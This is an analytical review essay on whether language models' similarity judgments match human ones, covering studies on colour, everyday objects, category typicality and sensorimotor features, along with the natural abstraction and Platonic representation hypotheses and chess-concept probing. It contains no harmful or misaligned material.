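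People blind from birth, like language models trained only on text, have to learn about colour without seeing it. Locke and Hume thought that such a person could have no real idea of colour. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies that suggest otherwise. Saysani and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from birth have a striking understanding of which colours are similar, and Kim and colleagues (2020) found the same for the colours of objects.

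Unlike a language model, a blind person can ask questions, feels the warmth of things that others call red, and has the same kind of brain as sighted people. The studies of blind people therefore show that language can pass on colour similarity to another human, but not whether text would be enough for a learner with nothing else in common with us. The results from language models show that it is enough, at least for the broad structure. The studies of blind people also provide evidence that the models can't, namely that human minds use this information.

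Sighted people also seem to use colour knowledge that comes from language. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes a review by Bi of brain-imaging studies, which found such knowledge in both blind and sighted people. Sighted people also had a second kind, which comes from the senses. This complicates using sighted people as the standard for every test. When they rate how similar two patches on a screen are, they can see the colours, but they also know the colours' names and what others say about them. A model's agreement with their ratings could come entirely from the knowledge that they also learned through language.

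## How far does the likeness reach beyond colour?

A formula like CIELAB roughly predicts how similar people will judge two colours to be, but no one has a comparable formula for objects. A cup resembles a bowl in use and a bucket in shape, so anyone who says which it resembles more has somehow weighed use against shape. Objects are therefore a harder test of whether a model has picked up the human standard, and the prompt contains no digits from which the model could calculate similarity.

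### Everyday objects

Much of the research uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects with everyday names in American English. Each object has a definition and several photographs, and people have made more than four million odd-one-out choices among the photographs.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared these choices with the embeddings of LLaMA3-70B, a base model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. A name like "bat" has several meanings, so to get an embedding for the object itself, they used the model as a reverse dictionary. The prompt lists some definitions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ends with a new definition and an arrow. After "Earth's natural satellite ⇒", the model should produce "moon". It gave the right word 80% of the time with one example in the prompt, and 89%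 with 24. The researchers took the embedding at the last arrow, just before the model names the object.

They then used the distances between embeddings to predict three kinds of human judgment:

- Similarity ratings for the 999 word pairs in SimLex-999, a test that separates similarity from mere association. (Coffee and cups go together, but they are not alike.)
- More than 450,000 odd-one-out choices. The two objects with the closest embeddings counted as the similar pair.
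- The categories of 962 objects. Each object went to whichever of 23 categories had the closest average embedding.

For comparison, they ran the same tests on fastText, an older method, and on "sense vectors", which combine fixed word embeddings with a hand-built dictionary of word senses.

| Embeddings | Correlation with word similarity ratings | Odd-one-out choices predicted | Objects put in the right category |
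|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | .776 | 52.4% | 90.6% |
| Sense vectors | .513 | 49.7% | 85.1% |
| fastText | .464 | 43.5% | 77.9% |

Guessing would get 33.3% of the odd-one-out choices right, and the noise ceiling is 67.7%. LLaMA3-70B covers about 56% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling, compared with 48% for the sense vectors and 30% for fastText. LLaMA3-70B is far ahead on the word pairs, but on the objects its accuracy is less than three percentage points above that of the sense vectors. The category test is also easier than it looks, because the researchers left out objects that belong to more than one category.

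The 52.4% probably understates what the model has learned. It comes from raw distances between embeddings, with no attempt to find out which parts of the embedding matter most to people. People also saw photographs, while the model had only definitions, and the definition of a mug doesn't include the colour of the one in the photograph. The model did worst on the choices where people had relied mainly on colour or texture.

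People rely a good deal on colour, shape and texture when they judge how similar objects are. Researchers have used human choices on THINGS to derive 66 dimensions that together predict which objects people treat as similar. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for them. Many are kinds of thing, such as "animal-related", "food-related" and "tools or elongated", but others are "red", "white", "black", "orange", "circular or round" and "decay-related or grainy". A model can rate scarlet as close to crimson, as GPT-4 apparently does, and still give colour less weight than people do when it compares a fire engine with a tomato.

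Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to language models. They collected 4.7 million answers about the same 1,854 objects, some from text-only models and some from *multimodal* models, which also take images. They used the answers to infer a similarity structure, which also had 66 dimensions, most of them easy for a person to interpret. It grouped objects in much the way that people do. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' structure shares fundamental features with the human one but is not identical. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, reports that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's. This fits the gap in colour and texture that Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in a text-only model. The equal number of dimensions is weaker evidence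 than it seems, since the number in such methods depends partly on the settings and the amount of data.

Du and colleagues tested how models report similarity, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested how a model organises its processing, a distinction drawn in the first section. Having both kinds of test for one set of objects is useful. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) has since applied a similar task to more than 70 models.

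How similar two things are also depends on the feature being compared. Among animals, a cheetah is near the top for speed but in the middle for size. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature. For the size of animals, they gave the model a whale and an ant as the two extremes, subtracted the ant's embedding from the whale's to get a direction from small to large, and measured how far along it each other animal fell. The median correlation with human ratings was .82, compared with .95 between two halves of the human sample. The worst result was for how old different items of clothing seem. Supplying the extremes must help, but the other items' positions still came from the model's embeddings.

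The same team also used LLaMA3-70B's embeddings to predict brain activity in three people who had looked at pictures of 720 of the objects in a scanner. A linear formula based on the embeddings predicted part of the response in many visual areas, especially those that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. An embedding derived from human similarity judgments predicted more of the response than the model's did in the early visual areas, which handle simple visual features. The model's embeddings therefore seem to lack roughly the same information as its odd-one-out choices.

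Whether the model uses this structure is less certain. Across 67 models, those whose structure was closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of .83. But bigger models trained on more text tend to do better at everything, so we would expect this correlation even if the structure of object concepts didn't help with reasoning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues accept that models don't necessarily use these embeddings when they produce ordinary text.

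The researchers also gave the model a misleading example, which paired a definition with a wrong label, such as a random letter. The prompt ended with the same definition. With no other examples, the model copied the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, it gave the right word more often. They take this as evidence that the model infers a concept from its relations to other concepts. A simpler explanation is that the extra examples show that the task is to name the object defined, not to repeat the label.

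### Categories and their best examples

People judge some members of a category to be better examples of it than others. They rate a robin above a bat as an example of a bird (some people will accept a bat as a bird of sorts), and an orange above a squash as an example of a fruit. Psychologists call this *typicality*, and Eleanor Rosch measured it for hundreds of items in the 1970s. A model could agree with people about which animals are birds and still rate their typicality quite differently.

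Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested for both kinds of likeness. They digitised the ratings from two of Rosch's studies and a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then compared these ratings with the embeddings of more than 40 models.

To test the boundaries, they used k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is as near as possible to the centre of its cluster. They chose as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured agreement with *adjusted mutual information*, which reflects how much knowing an item's cluster helps to predict its human category. Like the adjusted Rand index for colour names, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 at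 each model's best layer. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the second average a little, but every model was clearly above chance.

Size made almost no difference in English. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger, and older methods like fastText were not far behind. In OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout training, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. Larger models did outperform smaller ones when Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, probably because the smaller ones had seen too little text in those languages. This suggests that broad categories are among the easiest parts of the human standard to learn from text, since learning them takes little more than a record of which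 words appear in similar contexts.

Results were much worse for typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with the human typicality ratings. The correlation was .38 for BERT and below .15 for most *decoder* models, which predict the next token and include nearly all current chatbots.

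These low figures come from *static* embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before it does any processing. That could explain much of the weakness, because a decoder may store "screwdriver" as "screw" and "driver" and only combine them into the meaning of the whole word in later layers. Shani and colleagues averaged the pieces, and that average may not represent a screwdriver well. But splitting can't be the whole explanation. The number of pieces per item didn't correlate with their results, and Google's Gemma models, which split the items no more than BERT does, were among the weak ones.

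They also tried *contextual* embeddings, taken from inside the model as it processed sentences such as "This is a robin." These correlated even less with typicality, so the use of static embeddings alone doesn't explain the weak result. But the contextual embeddings came from the layer that had best separated the categories. That layer may well separate birds from furniture by representing all birds similarly, which would leave little difference between a robin and a penguin. Other layers might preserve typicality better.

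The choice of measure may also matter. "Bird" is a more general word than "robin" and appears in different kinds of sentence, so the distance between them reflects more than how good an example a robin is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues took embeddings at the point where the model was about to name an object, and supplied a scale to measure them against. The resulting orderings within categories agreed well with people's. They tested features such as speed and size, not typicality, but their results make it quite likely that the models contain more information about typicality than the distance from "robin" to "bird" reveals. Shani and colleagues didn't ask the models for typicality ratings, so their finding concerns how models organise categories, not what they can report about them.

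### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues explain the difference between people and models as a difference in what each is good at. Any set of categories has to strike a balance. A few big categories are cheap to use but lump unlike things together, and many small ones preserve the differences but are expensive. They score this balance with the formula

L = I(X;C) + β × D,

where a lower L is better. D, the distortion, is the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its category. I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that an item's category provides about which item it is. For n items in categories of sizes n_c,

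I(X;C) = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c.

With eight items in one category, this is 0 bits, because knowing the category doesn't narrow down which of the eight you have. With two categories of four it is 1 bit, and with eight categories of one it is 3 bits. The weight β determines how much distortion counts, and Shani and colleagues set it to 1.

The clusters from the models' embeddings had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning and allow more flexible reasoning.

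I(X;C) depends only on the sizes of the categories, but D needs a position for every item. The human data contain categories and ratings but no positions, so the distances for the human categories presumably come from embeddings too. K-means works by making D as small as it can, so its clusters will almost always be more compact in the embedding space than categories people drew up without reference to that space. The method therefore almost guarantees the models' advantage. This advantage confirms that people's categories aren't the most compact way to divide up a model's embeddings, which was already clear from the agreement score of 0.55. A low L also doesn't seem to help the models much, since Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

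The finding about typicality doesn't depend on this argument and is more important here. A model whose categories have the right boundaries but the wrong typical members could agree with people about clear cases and still apply a word differently to borderline ones.

### The senses and the body

Many human standards of similarity come from having a body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings from four models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM 2 and Gemini from Google. (They are a different team from Xu, Zhang and colleagues.) The human ratings came from two large existing surveys and covered 18 features in three groups:

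- seven *non-sensorimotor* features, including how good or bad the thing is (*valence*), how exciting it is, how big it is and how easy it is to imagine
- six *sensory* features, such as how much people experience the thing by smell, touch or sight
- five *motor* features, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand, the mouth or the torso.

The models got almost the same instructions as the people. When the researchers asked how much the model itself experienced a flower by smelling, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked instead how much human beings experience a flower that way.

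People disagree about such ratings, so Xu, Peng and colleagues used agreement between individuals as the benchmark. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individuals less than those individuals agreed with one another.

| Features | Total | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
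| Sensory | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensory and motor features had far fewer pairs of people to compare, which makes a model's shortfall harder to detect. The real decline may therefore be steeper than it appears in the table.

The paper also uses representational similarity analysis to compare words on several features at once. Pasta and roses are alike in having a strong smell, but a person who also considers taste, touch and appearance will put pasta closer to noodles. On this comparison, the likeness between models and people falls unevenly, although the abstract describes a decrease from non-sensorimotor to sensory features and a minimum for motor ones. For the OpenAI models, the average correlation was only .01 to .03 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, and then about .21 lower for motor features. For the Google models, it was already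 more than .2 lower for sensory features, with no significant difference between sensory and motor.

The models' ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a thing is) were among their strongest results, correlating with people's at .90 for GPT-3.5 and .93 for GPT-4. Valence depends on the creature that encounters the thing, so the models have learned at least one human-relative standard almost completely. The motor features are just as human-relative, yet the models do badly on them, so they can't be failing just because a feature is peculiar to people. A more likely explanation, suggested by Xu, Peng and colleagues, is that people write less about how their bodies move. They often say whether they like things, but rarely mention what their torso does when they pick up a suitcase. The other explanation the researchers suggest is that knowledge of action depends more on having a body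 than knowledge of colour does.

These ratings measure how far people experience something through a given sense, such as coffee through smell, not which other smells coffee resembles. The earlier tests with pitch and taste used direct questions about resemblance, and a model could do well on one kind of question and badly on the other. The models' ratings are also only reports, and the researchers could not examine the embeddings because the models are closed.

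### What training on images changed

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. If training on images helps, GPT-4 and Gemini should improve on the text-only models most for the features most closely related to vision. Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings of each feature correlated with their ratings for sight. The correlation was .69 for imageability and close to zero for taste. Its strength accounted for 70% of the variation across the 18 features in the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% in the improvement from PaLM 2 to Gemini.

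Some details support the idea that images were responsible. GPT-4's correlation with people rose from .71 to .93 for concreteness, which is closely related to vision. It hardly changed for excitement (.64 for both models) or for how much control a word makes people feel (.62 to .63), although there was plenty of room to improve on both.

Training on pictures may not explain why GPT-4 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did, because GPT-4 was also a bigger and better model in other ways. It improved on taste too, which pictures are unlikely to explain. GPT-3.5's agreement with individuals about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between people, while for GPT-4 the gap was 0.05. On sight, GPT-3.5 was 1.44 below people and GPT-4 was 0.47 above. Google's models give even less support to the idea that pictures helped, because Gemini was still 1.79 standard deviations below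 people on sight, compared with 2.10 for PaLM 2.

Xu, Peng and colleagues also briefly tested DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as confirmation that models still struggle with the senses and the body. The result also casts doubt on their view that training on images explains GPT-4's improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text. Better training on text may account for much of that improvement, which would match the results for colour. The multimodal models' advantage in the odd-one-out task may be an exception, since people made those choices from photographs.

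### Does one structure lie behind the answers?

Every result so far depends on the assumption that a model has a similarity structure and that the given task measures it. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) doubt this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They measured the similarities among 30 concepts (15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians) in three ways. The first was to list features of each concept, check which features applied to which concepts, and count the overlap. The second was to choose which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The last was to rate the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

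The human data came from very different groups. Dutch-speaking Belgian students had listed the features years earlier, and American online workers made the choices and ratings. Suresh and colleagues turned the results of each task into a spatial map, aligned the maps, and calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map could be explained by another. Then they gave GPT-3 the same tasks.

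| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

People's answers are consistent across tasks, languages and countries, while GPT-3's are much less consistent even though they come from a single model. Suresh and colleagues think this is because people use a common core of concepts for every task. A language model's embeddings depend on the surrounding text, so it may have no such core, and the structure a researcher finds may depend on how the researcher asked. If they are right, a model may have no single similarity structure, and a high correlation on one task does not predict a high correlation on another.

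The evidence only partly supports this conclusion, because nearly all the incoherence comes from one task, rating on a seven-point scale. GPT-3's feature lists and choices agree with each other as well as people's choices and ratings do, and both are close to the human maps. The feature lists account for 78% to 89% of the variation in the three human maps, and the choices for 69% to 82%. Only the ratings are far off, at 14% to 51%. Perhaps GPT-3 couldn't use the scale. Suresh and colleagues avoided special prompting, whereas Marjieh and colleagues had put three human-rated examples in every prompt. When Suresh and colleagues had some models reason step by step, the models' answers became more like people's, but only some of the models became more coherent, and none came close to the human level of coherence.

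The human figures may also be inflated, because the maps made from people's choices and from their ratings showed little beyond the broad contrast between tools and reptiles. The 96% may mostly reflect that people never confuse the two.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion two years later. They varied the number of examples in their reverse-dictionary prompts and compared the resulting similarity structures of the 1,854 objects. The structure from one example correlated at .80 with the structure from 120, and the structure from 24 examples correlated with it at .97. They call this structure "context-independent". The result addresses one version of the worry, since the arrangement of a base model's embeddings doesn't change whenever the surrounding text does.

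Suresh and colleagues were worried about a change of task, but here the task stayed the same. Whether the prompt had 24 definitions or 120, the model had to name the object that fits a definition. For features like speed and size, Xu, Zhang and colleagues used a different prompt and took new embeddings from it, so their successes don't all come from a single structure. They also didn't compare the model's answers across tasks, which is where GPT-3 had failed.

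The two studies also differ in the size and generation of the model, the number of items, and whether the researchers examined answers or embeddings, so neither refutes the other. To settle the question, someone would have to give a current open model all three of Suresh and colleagues' tasks on items that are hard to tell apart, with a few rated examples so that it can use the scale. Thirty kinds of bird would be enough. If the same birds were close to the robin in the maps from all three tasks, we could reasonably speak of the model's similarity structure for birds, and then ask how closely it matches ours.

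## Is the likeness copied from people or forced by the world?

A language model may treat red as more similar to orange than to blue because it learned from text written by people who do. Or it may do so because red really is more similar to orange, in some way that any good learner would pick up. Both explanations assume that text carries information about similarity even when nobody writes that two things are alike.

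### How text carries similarity

Words that people use in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists call this the *distributional hypothesis*. Suppose someone counts how often three colour words appear near "blood", "sea" and "sunset" in a small collection of texts, and gets these (invented) numbers:

| Word | blood | sea | sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| orange | 2 | 1 | 9 |
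| blue | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Each row is a crude embedding with three entries. For red and orange, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 16 + 1 + 54 = 71. The lengths of the two rows are √101 and √86, so the cosine is 71/93.2 = .76. For red and blue it is 29/93.2 = .31. Red is therefore closer to orange than to blue, as it is for people, even though making the table didn't require looking at any colours.

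Raw counts have a weakness, which is that very common words appear near everything. A standard correction is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word appears near another with how often it appears in general:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a near b) / P(a) ].

If "orange" makes up 1% of all words but 4% of the words near "red", the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If it makes up 1% of both, the PMI is 0. Learning to predict words pushes a language model toward capturing similar statistics, though it doesn't fill in a table of PMI values.

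Counts of which words appear near each other depend on both the world and the people describing it. "Red" and "orange" both appear near "sunset" partly because air scatters blue light out of low sunlight, which would happen even if nobody wrote about it. They also appear there because English speakers have separate words for the two colours, think sunsets are worth describing, and have eyes that respond to that part of the spectrum. The counts are therefore consistent with the likeness being copied from people and with it being forced by the world.

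### Why agreement among language models can't settle it

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the language models with better test scores tend to share one structure for everyday objects. That structure could come from the world or from a human standard recorded in the text, since these models learned from much the same text and good learners would converge in either case. Comparing more language models would not show which explanation is right, just as buying several copies of the morning paper, in Wittgenstein's example, would not show whether a report in it is true.

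Groupings that differ between human communities are more informative. GPT-4 divided blue into two categories when prompted in Russian but not in English, which fits copying much better than a structure that the world imposes on everyone. Even this result needs careful interpretation, because the people who wrote the text are part of the world a language model has to predict. A model that predicted Russian text perfectly would have to learn where Russian speakers draw the line between the two blues, however arbitrary that line was. The more useful question is whether a learner with no access to human records would arrive at the same groupings, and several hypotheses predict that it often would.

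### Natural abstractions and alien concepts

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed one of these, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it, either in space or along a chain of causes. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, an atom-by-atom description of a wheel would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but the wheel's effects on the rest of the world depend on only a handful, such as its shape and how it turns. A mind that needs to predict wheels, whatever its goals, should save effort by keeping track of those few numbers. The hypothesis is that very different minds will therefore settle on the same summaries, and that these are roughly the concepts people already use.

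This is close to what Lewis wanted from natural properties, except that it ranks them by their usefulness for prediction instead of their distance from physics. Some everyday concepts would therefore rank higher than they do on Lewis's scale, since "wheel" is far from electric charge but is an excellent summary. However, according to AISafety.info, nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, and it doesn't yet have a good technical definition.

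Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects nearly the opposite. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's view that whatever is inside GPT-3 is very likely "incredibly alien", and gives that view a 10–20% chance of being basically right. In a reply below the post, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky writes that he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI has a distinct concept of electrons. He expects less overlap with human concepts when they concern action, and least when their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a mind that never experiences effort may have no category for things that are easy to understand.

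*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives two reasons to expect AI concepts to diverge from human ones. There may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, in which case human needs and brains largely determined which one we use. Or there may be better ways than ours, in which case a more capable learner should abandon our concepts. The essay describes this as likely for physics and mathematics but unlikely for dogs and tables, since the best way to predict what people call a dog is probably to use the features people use.

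Colour is a test of Yudkowsky's view. Whether scarlet resembles crimson more than navy depends on the judge's eyes, so colour similarity is more like "easy to understand" than "electron". If he is right, an AI that learned independently of humans might well not share our judgements of colour similarity. Language models do share them, which either counts against him or suggests that the models got them from us. Another reply to Wentworth gives a reason to favour the second explanation. It argues that anything that has to predict people will need to represent what people care about, regardless of its own concerns. The same argument applies to how colours look to people. An AI could then represent human concepts very well as facts about humans, but use different concepts for its own planning.

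### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about minds in general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more testable claim about neural networks. It proposes that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Images and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects, and a good enough learner should be able to infer the objects from either set.

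Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect networks to converge on the same way of representing the world. Training on more tasks leaves fewer options, because a representation has to work well for all of them. Bigger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which should lead them to the same one.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world of discrete events, each with exactly one picture and one word. Two words then appear together exactly as often as the events they stand for, and so do the two pictures. A *contrastive* learner, which learns to tell pairs that really occurred together from random pairs, does best when the similarity of two embeddings equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the items they represent, plus a constant. Since the PMI is the same for the words as for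 the pictures, a learner trained only on text and one trained only on images will end up with the same similarity structure.

The proof holds strictly only when pictures and text carry the same information, and real text doesn't meet that condition. It contains "Red Army" without any army being red, and one picture has many possible captions. Huh and colleagues accept this limit. They ask how words could convey what a total solar eclipse is like, or how an image could show "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of shared information will limit convergence in practice.

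The most relevant experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is about colour. It calculated the PMI between colours from 300,000 pairs of pixels, each pair no more than four pixels apart, in a standard set of small photographs. The calculation treated the colours as labels, so it couldn't use the fact that their RGB codes are close. The resulting arrangement looks much like the human one in CIELAB. This makes sense because neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface under slightly different light, so similar colours tend to occur together. The arrangements from two text-only models, one contrastive and one trained to fill in missing words, also look much like the human one.

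This is evidence that human colour similarity, or something like it, can be found without human words. But the data still reflect a good deal of human vision. People photographed things that interested them, using cameras that record three colour channels because human eyes have three types of cone. Bees see ultraviolet, so photographs taken with a camera built for bees might produce a different arrangement.

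Huh and colleagues ran a broader test, comparing image models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to the image model and the ten captions closest to that image's caption according to the language model, then counted how many of the captions belonged to the ten images. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the best score was 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches, so the agreement is not just chance. They leave open whether the remaining 84% is noise or a major difference.

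### What later tests found

Two papers from 2026 examined that gap. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that some widely used measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Embeddings with more numbers produce more accidental similarity. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that images no longer went with their own captions, and measuring how high the scores still were.

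The correction greatly changed the results of measures that compare whole structures. On the most widely used of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from .86 to .45. On the measure that counts shared neighbours, it stayed near .85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which items are near which, but not about how far apart they are. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis and name it after Aristotle.

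Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so two models will both pick it even if they measure similarity between cars differently. Among millions, an image model can pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. In their test of one image model and one language model, the score for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

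A score like this would fall somewhat for any imperfect match, because the test gets harder as the items get closer together. But when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way, two image models, or two language models, compared with each other still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Each kind of model has a consistent fine structure, and the two structures differ. Longer captions improved agreement between image and language models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words and the difference remained.

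Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories and differ within them, but one of their results fits this less well. When they compared how image and language models rank the distances between images within a single category, such as one breed of dog, agreement reached 77–85% of the level between two image models. For distances across all categories at once, it was only 51–58%. So the models seem to agree fairly well within a category and about the broad layout, but less well about how the two fit together.

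They also found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models has weakened. Recent language models that score higher on reasoning and general knowledge no longer agree more with image models, although the old trend partly continues for scores on simpler language tests.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, on a whole-structure measure, untrained language models with random parameters were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so that likeness has to come from the shared design or from the measure. The paper attributes the likeness that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated by size, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Still, the result shows that a high score for agreement between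 networks isn't evidence of learning unless untrained networks score lower.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that they converge on whatever produces their observations. For a model that learns from text, that includes the habits of writers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on the test of agreement, and that the training procedure determines which tests they reliably pass.

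The coarse agreement is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out copying. Models trained separately on images and on text form similar broad categories, and some of the image models had no captions to learn from. But people chose what to photograph and which photographs to include in the collections, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often design AI systems to resemble people. The tests also included no human judgments, so they don't show whether the models agree with people as well as with each other.

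### Convergence without a privileged structure

The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), from the forum LessWrong, accepts that learners often converge on similar concepts but denies that this reveals much about the world. It borrows an idea from evolutionary biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all had to swim fast through water. Their shape also depends on having a backbone; squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks. The post argues that learners likewise arrive at similar concepts when they have similar data, limits and tasks, and may stop agreeing when one of these changes.

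Its main example is image recognition. A standard network and a person both call a photograph of an apple an apple. But changing the pixels so slightly that a person barely notices can make the network confidently call it a toaster. The network's concept matched the human one only on ordinary photographs. Fort and colleagues trained networks to give consistent answers when the same image appeared at several resolutions, and these networks were much harder to fool. The changes that did fool them also made sense to people. For example, the changes that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and gave it spikes. The network therefore needed both photographs and a particular constraint on how it processed them to form a human-like concept of an elephant.

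Several readers objected that the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the one it is meant to replace. If the relevant pressures are just to predict well and save resources, every learner is under them, and "what similar learners converge on" becomes "what all learners converge on". The hypothesis may also be impossible to disprove, because any agreement between two learners can be attributed to similar pressures and any disagreement to different ones. To be useful, it has to specify in advance which differences will matter, as it does for resolution.

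One reader suggested a clearer way to separate the natural abstraction hypothesis from the convergent one. Whether things form a cluster depends on the dimensions used to compare them, so natural clusters need a natural choice of dimensions. For example, the colours #100000 and #000010 are a very dark red and a very dark blue, and both look black. In RGB they are only 23 apart, out of a possible 442. But HSL, which describes colours by hue, saturation and lightness, puts them at hues of 0° and 240° with full saturation, as far apart in hue as pure red and pure blue. On this reader's account, the natural abstraction hypothesis needs one system of dimensions to be objectively better than the rest, while the convergent one only needs learners to have similar systems.

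Another reader replied that research on natural abstractions avoids the problem by using information theory, where the quantities stay the same when someone relabels the dimensions. This is a good answer to the RGB and HSL puzzle, but it doesn't solve the grue problem. The calculations start from a probability distribution over everything, including things nobody has observed yet, so anyone who has that distribution has already chosen between green and grue for the emeralds still in the ground.

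### Learners without human text

The hypotheses make different predictions about systems that have never read human text. If human standards of similarity appear in such a system, copying from text can't explain them. Researchers then have to check what else in the system came from people.

Chess is a promising case because its rules define a small world of their own. Players have concepts such as the knight outpost, a square where a pawn protects a knight and no enemy pawn can attack it. Outposts are valuable for reasons that have little to do with human eyes and bodies, so we might expect any strong player, human or not, to discover them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six such concepts in an 18-layer, 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

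They took positions that experts had labelled by concept, recorded the network's internal numbers for each, and looked for a direction that separated positions with the concept from those without it. They repeated this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting back rank, so memorised openings don't help. The table gives accuracies for the best of their three methods, and for both columns they fitted it to standard chess.

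| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 85% | 76% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83% | 77% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% |

Accuracy was highest in the early layers, at up to about 85%, and had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network starts with human concepts and moves towards alien ones as it works out the best move. If so, the case supports both sides, because chess itself leads a learner to human concepts and then beyond them.

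Both halves of that conclusion are less certain than they look. The early layers are close to the board description that the network receives, and several of the concepts are largely about where the pawns are, so a simple formula might find them in the description itself or in an untrained network. None of the four experiments tested this. The fall in later layers may only show that the network drops information it no longer needs once it is choosing a move, and a person who has decided to castle may also have stopped thinking about the centre. The lower scores on Chess960 could come from the formula, which was fitted only to standard positions, rather than from the network.

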